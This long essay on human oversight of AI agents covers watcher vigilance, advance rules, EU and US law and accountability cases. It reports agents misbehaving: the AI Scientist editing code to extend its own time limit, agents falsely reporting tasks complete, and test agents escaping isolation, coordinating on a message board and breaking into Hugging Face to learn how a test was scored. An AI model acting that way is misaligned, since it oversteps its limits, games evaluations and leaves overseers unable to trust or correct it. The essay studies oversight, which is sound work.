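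Researchers in the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. They study the agents' outputs and logs after each run, which takes less effort than watching them continuously. In one task, the agent had to decide from video when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they didn't, something had gone wrong before the agent classified anything.

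He could make this check in seconds because he knew how flies walk. Somebody without that knowledge could have studied the same graph for an hour and still not been able to tell. He also liked a simple rule, which counted a leg as swinging if its speed was above a fixed line on the graph, because he could see whether the rule was working. He accepted that a more complicated method might be just as valid, but it would have been harder to inspect.

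The graph could miss some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the video frame before or after the correct one. The lines on the graph still alternate and the code runs without errors. Quick checks are useful, but a watcher needs to know which errors they miss. In the branch cleanup, a count of the remaining branches would take seconds to read and would show if the agent had deleted far too many, but not if it had deleted the expected number and chosen the wrong branches.

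A person controls an agent reliably only through limits the agent can't change. Passi and Singh report that the company Sakana AI tested an agent called the AI Scientist with a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An engineer relying on that limit would have expected the agent to stop. Similarly, a user who tells an agent not to use the shared server has less control than one who withholds the password.

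Passi and Singh also want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its access, inspect its records, order a rerun or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. They say this should be part of the person's job, not voluntary work on top of a full day. The time involved supports their view, since looking in on three agents for one minute in five takes 12 minutes in every 24, or half the working day, not counting time spent answering requests.

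### Being able and willing to do the job

A person could have all of this and still oversee badly. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) summarises a different set of four conditions, which Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. Overseers must know enough about the system, have the power to change what happens, be able to stay attentive and respond to what they notice, and have a motive to do the job. The first two largely match Passi and Singh's components. The other two concern the person, and a company can't supply them by adding a button or a graph.

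Faas and colleagues spent three months following eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the task repetitive and felt cut off from the students. They also couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference, and the lecturer used the comments to change the assistant only once.

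A redesigned screen helped in part. Tutors liked having a filter for choosing which conversations to read, and they valued sharing examples with each other. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, which Faas and colleagues regard as a fault in the oversight arrangement that no screen could fix. The study is small and doesn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, and the tutors read logs instead of watching live. Still, its findings make it plausible that people lose interest in watching when their reports seem to have no effect.

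Mitchell and colleagues list the most remedies. Besides the breaks, rotation and planted errors discussed earlier, they suggest that overseers write down their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. In the branch cleanup, the user would list the branches they expect to lose, then compare the agent's list with their own. They also suggest that the software prompt overseers at important moments to state what assumption an approval rests on, and that it present a finished unit of work as one batch so that overseers judge related actions together.

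Mitchell and colleagues would also measure the overseer. The person may have stopped reading if the time spent on each review falls while the approval rate stays the same, or if that time doesn't rise when the agent's work gets more complicated. They admit that this is surveillance of employees and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, an overseer whose manager tracks minutes per review can leave the page open without reading it.

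The evidence for the list is indirect, because Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment and rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI. They mark some ideas as new, such as tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so users may switch off the measures that help them most.

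Careful review also takes time. If writing down a judgment first adds 2 minutes to each 4-minute request, and the person still looks in for one minute in five, each agent takes up 10 minutes in every 26. One person can then serve 2.6 agents, fewer than half of the original six. The extra time may be worthwhile for an agent with access to customers' data, but hardly for one that tidies files on a laptop.

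Mitchell and colleagues follow Sterz and colleagues in requiring that an overseer be competent, want to do the job well, and get some reward for doing it well. They conclude that the person who oversees an agent shouldn't benefit when its work gets approved. This is good advice, but most current arrangements ignore it because the overseer is usually the user, who wants the task finished.

### A written assignment for the branch cleanup

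A team could write these requirements down in a few lines before the agent starts. The assignment below, for thirty old branches on a shared server, has someone other than the user watch the agent and slows the agent enough for a person to follow. With six batches and a two-minute pause after each, the job takes a little over 12 minutes, which is short enough for one person to do nothing but watch. The assignment relies on a full copy of the server's branches because a batch could finish before anyone reacted.

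| | Assignment |
|---|---|
| What to watch | The list of branches on the server, the automated builds that depend on them and messages from colleagues. The agent's own commands are a secondary source. |
| Who watches | The engineer in charge of releases, who knows which branches the team keeps for repairs and has no other work during the cleanup. |
| How often | Once before the start, to mark the branches that must stay, and then after every batch of five deletions. The agent pauses for two minutes after each batch. |
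| Power to stop | The engineer may withdraw the agent's access to the server at any time, without asking the user or a manager, and can restore any branch from the copy. |
| If the engineer has to leave | The engineer withdraws the agent's access first. The cleanup resumes when the engineer returns or another named person takes over the assignment. |

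## Can rules set in advance replace watching?

Much of the protection in that assignment comes from decisions the team makes before the agent deletes anything, such as which branches must stay. Baum and colleagues want the oversight of AI agents to rely much more on this kind of advance work, which they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent acts, the person in charge sets its rules and limits and decides when it must ask for input. They then revise these based on what the agent did. In Baum and colleagues' view, neither approving the agent's actions nor watching them should be the person's main job.

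### The secretary agent

Baum and colleagues' main example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. If it handled 40 and she spent a minute checking each one, checking would take 40 minutes of every hour, leaving her little reason to delegate the work.

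She could review weekly totals instead, but these can hide a pattern. Suppose the agent receives 100 meeting requests in a week and declines 25, including 15 of the 20 from her students. It has declined 75 per cent of the students' requests and 12.5 per cent of everyone else's, which the total doesn't show. Even if she broke the total down by sender on Friday and saw the pattern, the 15 meetings with students would already be lost.

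Each refusal can look reasonable on its own, because students tend to ask at short notice, when the slot has already gone to a journalist or a collaborator. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time to someone with a good reason to see it, until confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would allow.

She could read more than the totals but less than everything, such as only the refusals to students. But to choose that check, she must already have decided that students matter more than journalists, which is the sort of decision Baum and colleagues want her to make in advance.

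### What the person writes down

Baum and colleagues call the written result a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content, shown here with invented entries for the secretary agent.

| Content | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what takes priority | Keep two afternoons a week free for research |
| Limits | What it may do, and with which tools, data and people | Never send out an unpublished manuscript |
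| Values | What to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Supervising students is one of my main duties |
| Conditions for asking | When to hand a decision back | Ask before declining the same student twice in a month |

A human secretary would pick up much of this by working in the department, and the research leader could ask whether the secretary understood why students mattered. Baum and colleagues argue that neither method is reliable with an agent, so the research leader has to write the reasons down. She can start from the duties that come with her roles as a supervisor and a member of a university.

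The agent then works within the agenda, which she revises after inspecting the record. Inspection can show her a priority she held but never stated, such as the one the refused students reveal. It can also show where the agent had to choose between two entries without guidance, and give other people grounds to object.

The written agenda works only if the agent is trained to respond to it or if restrictions inside and around the agent block what it forbids. In the example, a mail system that blocks outgoing files from the manuscripts folder would enforce one entry whatever the agent did.

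Singh and Szajnfarber propose a similar role, "human over the loop", which *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) describes as a position of power over a system's goals and constraints. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, modelled on the documents in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. The directives are meant for systems that act too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay attentive. Commanders would first rehearse in simulations that slow down a cyber defence or speed up a long undersea patrol.

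### Control without watching

Baum and colleagues base their proposal on a theory of *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) explains that control is called "meaningful" because involving a person achieves little if the system acts at a pace and scale the person can't follow. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two tests for such control.

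The *tracking* test is whether the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. To pass, the agent would have to start declining students more often if the research leader decided that they no longer came first. The *tracing* test is whether at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. Responsibility can go back to an earlier choice. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control at that moment, but may be responsible for having set off exhausted.

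A person could pass both tests without watching anything. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct. Someone who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some control over it.

A system can also track narrow reasons and miss broad ones. In an example Baum and colleagues take from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a self-driving car slows and gives way whenever it should but ignores the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the secretary agent has a reason for each refusal but neglects her commitment to her students. The agenda is meant to make the broad reasons available to the agent.

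Tracking is hard to verify because a log records only what the agent did, not what it would have done under other instructions. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out draft agendas in simulated or sandboxed runs, and the same method could test tracking. The research leader could delete the entry about students, rerun last week's messages and compare the refusals. If the refusals were the same, the entry probably had no effect on them.

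### Four ways to fail

A *specification failure* occurs when the person leaves something out or words it badly, as when the research leader never mentions students. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Some spent a long time on settings and instructions, while others kept the defaults. The developers found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needs. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent builds in the stop, but the developer wanted a setting for how long the stop should last.

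In a *translation failure*, the person's instructions are adequate but the software doesn't put them into a form the agent can use. For example, it might reduce "supervising students is one of my main duties" to a list of student email addresses, so the agent would decline a student who writes from a private account. Taking a week to pass revised instructions to the agent would also count.

A *compliance failure* occurs when the agent doesn't follow the agenda even though the software was supposed to make it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents sometimes follow instructions and sometimes "go on a tangent". Another had noticed that after 30 minutes or an hour of work, they did things nobody had asked for. The AI Scientist's attempt to extend its own time limit was a compliance failure.

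An *inspection failure* occurs when nobody checks the record against the agenda, or when the record is too poor to check. Many of the developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan. That is risky because, in a study cited by Baum and colleagues, agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

A student who can't get a meeting won't know which of these failures is to blame. Finding out requires records of what the research leader wrote, what reached the agent, what the agent did and what she later read. Baum and colleagues hold her responsible for poor specification and careless inspection, and the provider for translation and compliance. Without those records, she and the provider could each plausibly blame the other.

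### Who notices that it is time to ask?

Rules that tell an agent when to ask a person still require watching, because someone or something has to detect when the rules apply. Baum and colleagues want the agent to hand over to a person when it is uncertain, when a situation is new, when the stakes are high or when its actions as a whole are drifting from what the person wants. They assign much of this detection to software that monitors the agent and triggers a handover.

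Software can easily check some conditions, such as whether the agent is about to decline the same student twice in a month, but it has a much harder time detecting that a paragraph pasted into an email comes from an unpublished manuscript. Uncertainty is an especially weak trigger, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no uncertainty to report. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said that agents were wrong about why they had done something 10 per cent of the time, and very confident about it.

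Devitt's example of the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, shows the same dependence. The boat crosses the ocean on its own and switches to remote operation when it needs a person, for instance to avoid a collision. Its operators can stop watching only if something reliably detects other ships.

Inspection is also watching, done later. At 40 items an hour, a 40-hour week produces 1,600 records, and reading each for ten seconds would take almost four and a half hours. If the research leader read a random 100 instead, and the agent had forwarded manuscripts six times, she would have about a 32 per cent chance of seeing at least one of those cases and a 5 per cent chance of seeing two or more. She would probably need to see at least two to suspect a pattern.

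Baum and colleagues therefore require records that software can group and a person can read, so a million machine-readable justifications would not be enough. The paper does not specify how many records a person can inspect before vigilance fails. The radiologists who missed rare cancers could study the images at leisure, which is a reason to expect people to miss problems in records too. Grouping helps most with problems somebody has already thought of, because someone has to tell the software whether to group by sender, attachment or something else.

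### Unforeseen cases and the illusion of control

Nobody can write a rule for every case. Baum and colleagues reply that the agenda doesn't have to be complete, because it contains reasons as well as rules, and new facts can override a default. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited press requests, but not when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. The agent then has to recognize which facts matter, which can be difficult. Baum and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 study in which language models judged tidy ethical examples well but struggled to pick out what mattered among irrelevant details. Newer models may do better.

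Their other reply is that the person can revise the agenda after a surprise. That helps a refused student, who can have a meeting next week, but after a manuscript leaks, a revision protects only the next one. Actions that can't be undone therefore need a firm limit or an approval gate from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats approving every action as impossible for agents on long tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen partly by risk and reversibility, alongside monitoring and batch review.

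A well-written agenda and a file of inspections can also give an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal doesn't prevent this, but argue that it makes the pretence easier to identify. A real agenda gives reasons instead of just listing rules, a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and the person must still answer for harm even if the paperwork is complete. These differences help only if somebody examines the agenda and the inspections. An easy check is whether the agenda has changed. If it hasn't after six months and some 40,000 messages, then unless it was remarkably good to begin with, nobody has been reading the record.

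Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet their requirements. They conclude that if high-risk uses need anticipatory oversight and no system can yet support it, those uses should be postponed. Their account is therefore better read as a standard for future systems than as evidence that users can safely stop watching today's agents.

### A third category?

Baum and Laux class anticipatory oversight as a form of being on the loop, and so as a kind of switch rather than a third kind of oversight beside the gate and the switch. It differs from ordinary design because someone sets the constraints for a particular use while the system is in service, and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

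Their definition of an overseer nevertheless requires someone in a position to monitor and intervene. A research leader who wrote an agenda and never looked at the record would not meet it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), to which three of the four people who developed anticipatory oversight contributed, also defines oversight as monitoring and intervening. It accepts that watching in real time may be infeasible for some systems, which might *additionally* need limits set before deployment.

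Anticipatory oversight reassigns the job of watching rather than replacing it. Software watches while the agent works, and the person responds when called and inspects the record later. A classification by who watches can describe this arrangement if it also records when each party watches and what each can see.

Neither classification records who wrote the rules, though. Suppose two research leaders use the same agent, with the same automated monitor and weekly inspection, but the first wrote her own agenda and the second accepted the supplier's defaults. Both classifications would treat them alike, even if only the first leader's instructions mention students. Such differences already exist in practice. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study used agents that another team had set up, and didn't know how that team had chosen the model.

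## Whom does AI law make responsible for watching?

Users and suppliers can't always choose who watches an agent, because some laws assign the job. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that a machine makes on its own. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to monitor certain AI systems and stop them.

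Almost none of this applies to the branch cleanup. Article 22 covers only decisions about people, and most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the Act does not define an agent, so its duties depend largely on what the agent does and whom it affects. In their list of common agents, a coding agent is subject to transparency duties and perhaps cybersecurity rules. A recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails is high-risk and also subject to Article 22, so it is a better example here.

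Many agents are harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before the EU settled the final text, but Gardhouse and colleagues see similar doubts about agents now. For instance, it is unclear whether using an agent to train a company's own staff counts as vocational training, a high-risk use. A company may therefore not know whether the law requires it to have anyone watch the agent.

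### Approving a decision or monitoring a system

With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, in this example the employer. If a recruiter approves every rejection before the agent sends it, the employer can argue that the decision isn't solely automated.

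The recruiter can do that without watching the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering it ranked candidates lower if their CVs mentioned women's activities. A recruiter who approved such rejections one at a time could easily miss the bias, just as the research leader could miss the secretary agent's refusals to students.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against assuming that a human decision-maker makes a process less automated. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes software that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the software's recommendation. When people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants organisations to oversee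 it as if it acted alone. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and disclaims any legal interpretation. However, the EU's highest court has taken a partly similar position by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux note.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning the right into a rule on when organisations may take solely automated decisions, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop this change. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised text restated the right, with exceptions. Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to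 netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, but the package was still a proposal in November.

The AI Act focuses on overseeing the system rather than each decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must enable its overseers to understand what it can and can't do, monitor its operation, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system "in a safe state". It must also help them stay aware of how easily people rely on it too much. In Baum and Laux's terms, this overseer is a switch, whereas many readers take Article 22 of the GDPR to require a gate.

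Article 14 contains one gate, which applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a mistaken match can do great harm in these areas.

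An employer could satisfy one of these laws and break the other. Suppose a recruiter approves every rejection but nobody monitors the agent. The employer has a reasonable case under Article 22 but would breach its monitoring duty under the AI Act. Suppose instead that a trained colleague monitors the agent all day and can stop it, but the agent sends rejections unless she intervenes. The employer may satisfy the AI Act and still need one of the exceptions to Article 22. A lawyer assessing compliance with both laws would therefore need a record of who approves decisions and who monitors the agent.

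### Who owes each duty, and from when

Under the AI Act, the *provider* is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. For the recruitment agent, the provider might be a software company and the deployer might be the employer.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | What they have to do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the data | Avoid solely automated decisions with significant effects, unless an exception applies | Now |
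| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system's operation, and suspend its use and report if it presents a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
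| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale | Not postponed, but dependent on rules that are |

The provider has to make monitoring possible, and the employer has to choose the overseers and be responsible for the monitoring. None of these duties falls on the person who does the watching. The Act also never specifies when an overseer may look away, whereas British law on self-driving vehicles does.

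The provider decides much of what the employer has to watch for. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. Vague instructions leave the employer with little to do, while an instruction to check every ranking for bias gives it a duty that its staff may be unable to carry out. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, so someone could investigate a pattern of rejections later.

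Providers have to do a slower kind of watching. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. Under *Recital 155*, this should let providers improve their systems and correct problems in good time, and it should cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The software company might discover that its agent marks down candidates with career breaks at fifty employers, a pattern that no single employer has enough candidates to see. Fixing this would help future applicants but would probably come too late for those already rejected. Much of the evidence would have to come from employers, and Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide.

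The EU postponed Articles 14 and 26 in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Older systems can remain exempt for longer. If a provider puts a recruitment agent on the market in November 2027, these rules will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

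The amendment did not postpone Article 72, but it did postpone the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the requirements a provider must check the system against. Article 72 therefore probably has little effect yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

### Three kinds of oversight for an agent

Nannini and colleagues divide the oversight that agents may need into three kinds: retrospective, real-time and continuous. For the recruitment agent, a recruiter might read last week's rejections (retrospective), another might follow the agent's work and hold an email before it goes out (real-time), and an analyst might track how often candidates over fifty reach an interview (continuous).

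Article 14 requires each of these only where "appropriate and proportionate". On Nannini and colleagues' reading, the provider's risk assessment determines which ones apply. If an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing it afterwards isn't enough. The provider then has to build in ways to intervene in time, such as confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, an undo function or limits that the deployer can adjust. Much of this decision is therefore left to the company selling the agent, which in most cases also assesses its own compliance.

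Confirmation prompts are a doubtful way to meet that standard, since testers in Anthropic's experiment approved many dangerous commands. Nannini and colleagues worry more that waiting for approvals will slow the work and tempt organisations to reduce oversight. They want software that pauses only the steps that depend on the decision. For example, an agent could keep booking other candidates' interviews while a recruiter considers one rejection.

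They also want a record, for every proposed action, of who was notified, what that person decided and why. Without one, they argue, a provider can't show that oversight actually took place. Article 14 requires a system designed so that people *can* oversee it effectively. They read it as requiring effective oversight during use, which is stronger, and the provider usually isn't there when the employer uses the system. The record would still help an employer that had to defend itself.

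Nannini and colleagues' strictest conclusion is that agents cannot currently be placed on the EU market for high-risk uses if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace, for example because they build up memories over many sessions. A provider that can't detect the drift can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when the provider assessed it. However, they wrote in April 2026, and under the July amendment the main requirements they rely on won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

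### Does anyone have to carry out the provider's plan?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that deployers have to carry out the oversight that providers design. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26 as a duty to observe passively and suspend use if a risk appears. They also think the general duty to follow the instructions for use doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. If the software company specified a weekly bias review by two trained people, the employer might lawfully assign one competent person and skip the review.

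That reading is open to challenge, because Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This wording makes most sense if deployers are expected to implement those measures. Still, an employer seeking the cheapest lawful arrangement would find some support in the text for doing less.

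A conscientious employer could also struggle. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse it. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated the event that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. For example, a recruitment agent that has sent 200 rejections can't unsend them. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act doesn't make model developers disclose enough, so the software company may be unable to explain the agent's behaviour if it built the agent on another company's model.

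### Guidance in Singapore, incident reports in the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. It divides responsibility among an organisation's decision makers, its technical teams, its users and outside suppliers, and recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. Dividing responsibility this way is more realistic than leaving everything to one overseer. But an organisation that adopts the checkpoints still has to decide who watches the agent between them.

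California and New York have laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Both laws presuppose monitoring, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. California's list of incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, which would be very hard to discover without monitoring.

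The time limits for reporting start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that watches less may have less to report. California reduces this problem a little by making large developers publish how they identify incidents. The thresholds are also high, so a lost branch or a biased rejection wouldn't count. Neither law requires an employer who uses an agent to watch it.

The AI Act's rules on serious incidents have a similar weakness. Deployers must report an incident once they "have identified" it, and providers must report one when they can establish a causal link to their system. Gardhouse and colleagues expect that link to be hard to establish for agents, because the harm may come from a combination of the model, its tools and its settings, and different companies may hold the evidence.

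### A watcher without time to watch

The EDPS defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. By that definition, an employer that names an overseer who never looks at the agent has no oversight. The EDPS calls oversight effective only if the person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The AI Act uses the word "effectively" without a test for it, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds no clear standard yet for effective oversight.

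The Act addresses overseers' authority more clearly than the time they have. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Article 26(2) would count against an arrangement like that, because it requires overseers to have the necessary authority. But if the recruitment agent ranks 600 applications a day and its overseer has an hour to check them, she has six seconds for each, regardless of her training or her power to overrule the agent. A regulator could argue that the "necessary support" includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time or maximum workload.

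Banks get an even easier test. Article 26 treats a bank's duty to monitor a high-risk system as fulfilled if the bank complies with the financial rules on internal governance. Those rules may well produce good monitoring, but the AI Act has no separate test for whether anyone at the bank can notice that a lending agent has gone wrong.

Naming someone may be the easiest part for companies. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. It recommends recording who reviews, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, where they can escalate a problem and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This list is close to the written assignment for the branch cleanup but leaves out how often the person should look.

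Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge". According to Nannini and colleagues, she argues that the overseer is held responsible for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented, while organisations may weaken other safeguards because a person is there. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) describes her concern about civil servants who are formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the understanding or time to influence them. The AI Act doesn't itself impose this liability on the overseer, so the danger comes more from how employers, courts and the public assign blame afterwards.

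*Better together* identifies accountability as one purpose of human oversight, since people can be held legally liable and AI systems cannot. Naming a responsible person on a form partly serves that purpose, even if that person is unable to watch the system.

Fink would base human oversight on what people do well. She argues that they are poor at checking the accuracy of a system's outputs but can give the people affected a hearing. For the recruitment agent, software might check the rankings for bias while the recruiter hears objections from rejected candidates and can reopen their applications. Article 26 would help because it requires employers to tell candidates that they are subject to a high-risk system, and candidates are unlikely to object to a machine's role in a decision if they don't know about it.

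## Where does each classification leave nobody answerable?

An objection from a rejected candidate, or from a colleague who has lost a branch, achieves little unless somebody has to respond to it. To find out who that is, one can ask who acted, who had the job of watching, who could have noticed in time and who had to answer for the result. The answers differ in three cases: a death caused by an Uber test car in 2018, a fatal crash that led to a verdict against Tesla in 2025, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

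### The operator of Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel sat an Uber operator whose job was to monitor the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator to brake instead. The car covered roughly 100 metres in the last six seconds, and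 the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, was looking down for about five of them.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and deactivated Volvo's emergency braking. It could check operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. Uber had much longer to notice that its operators might not be watching than the few seconds the operator had to notice the pedestrian.

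The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls the NTSB's conclusions surprising because the NTSB accepted that people who monitor highly automated vehicles lose vigilance even in short sessions. This is a good argument for giving Uber's part more weight, but a weaker defence of the operator. Fading vigilance can explain why someone looking at the road fails to notice a pedestrian, but starting a television show is a choice. Still, the NTSB itself called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, which an employer could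 have expected and checked for.

### The driver and Tesla

In April 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Autopilot was steering, but the driver still had to watch the road, as drivers must at SAE International's level 2. His foot was also on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, so he was partly acting as well as failing to watch.

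In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver, who could have noticed the junction by looking up. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could also have prevented the crash, because it let people use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

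Someone who looked only at who was supposed to watch the system would have blamed only the driver. The jury also considered how Tesla had designed and sold it. One verdict can't establish how fault should usually be divided, but it shows that a driver's admitted neglect doesn't necessarily clear the company that relied on him to watch.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem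 to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

No person directed the attack, but people at OpenAI had several chances to anticipate it. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. Responders traced a security alert from 27 June to one of the hacking tests, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The events that led to the break-in began on 8 July.

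The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. Days later, on 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests after an alert about agents' activity on its systems.

The tests also ran without the automated reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later ran that reviewer on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A test of hacking ability needs a model that is free to hack, which is a reason to remove a reviewer that blocks actions, but less clearly a reason to remove one that only raises alarms.

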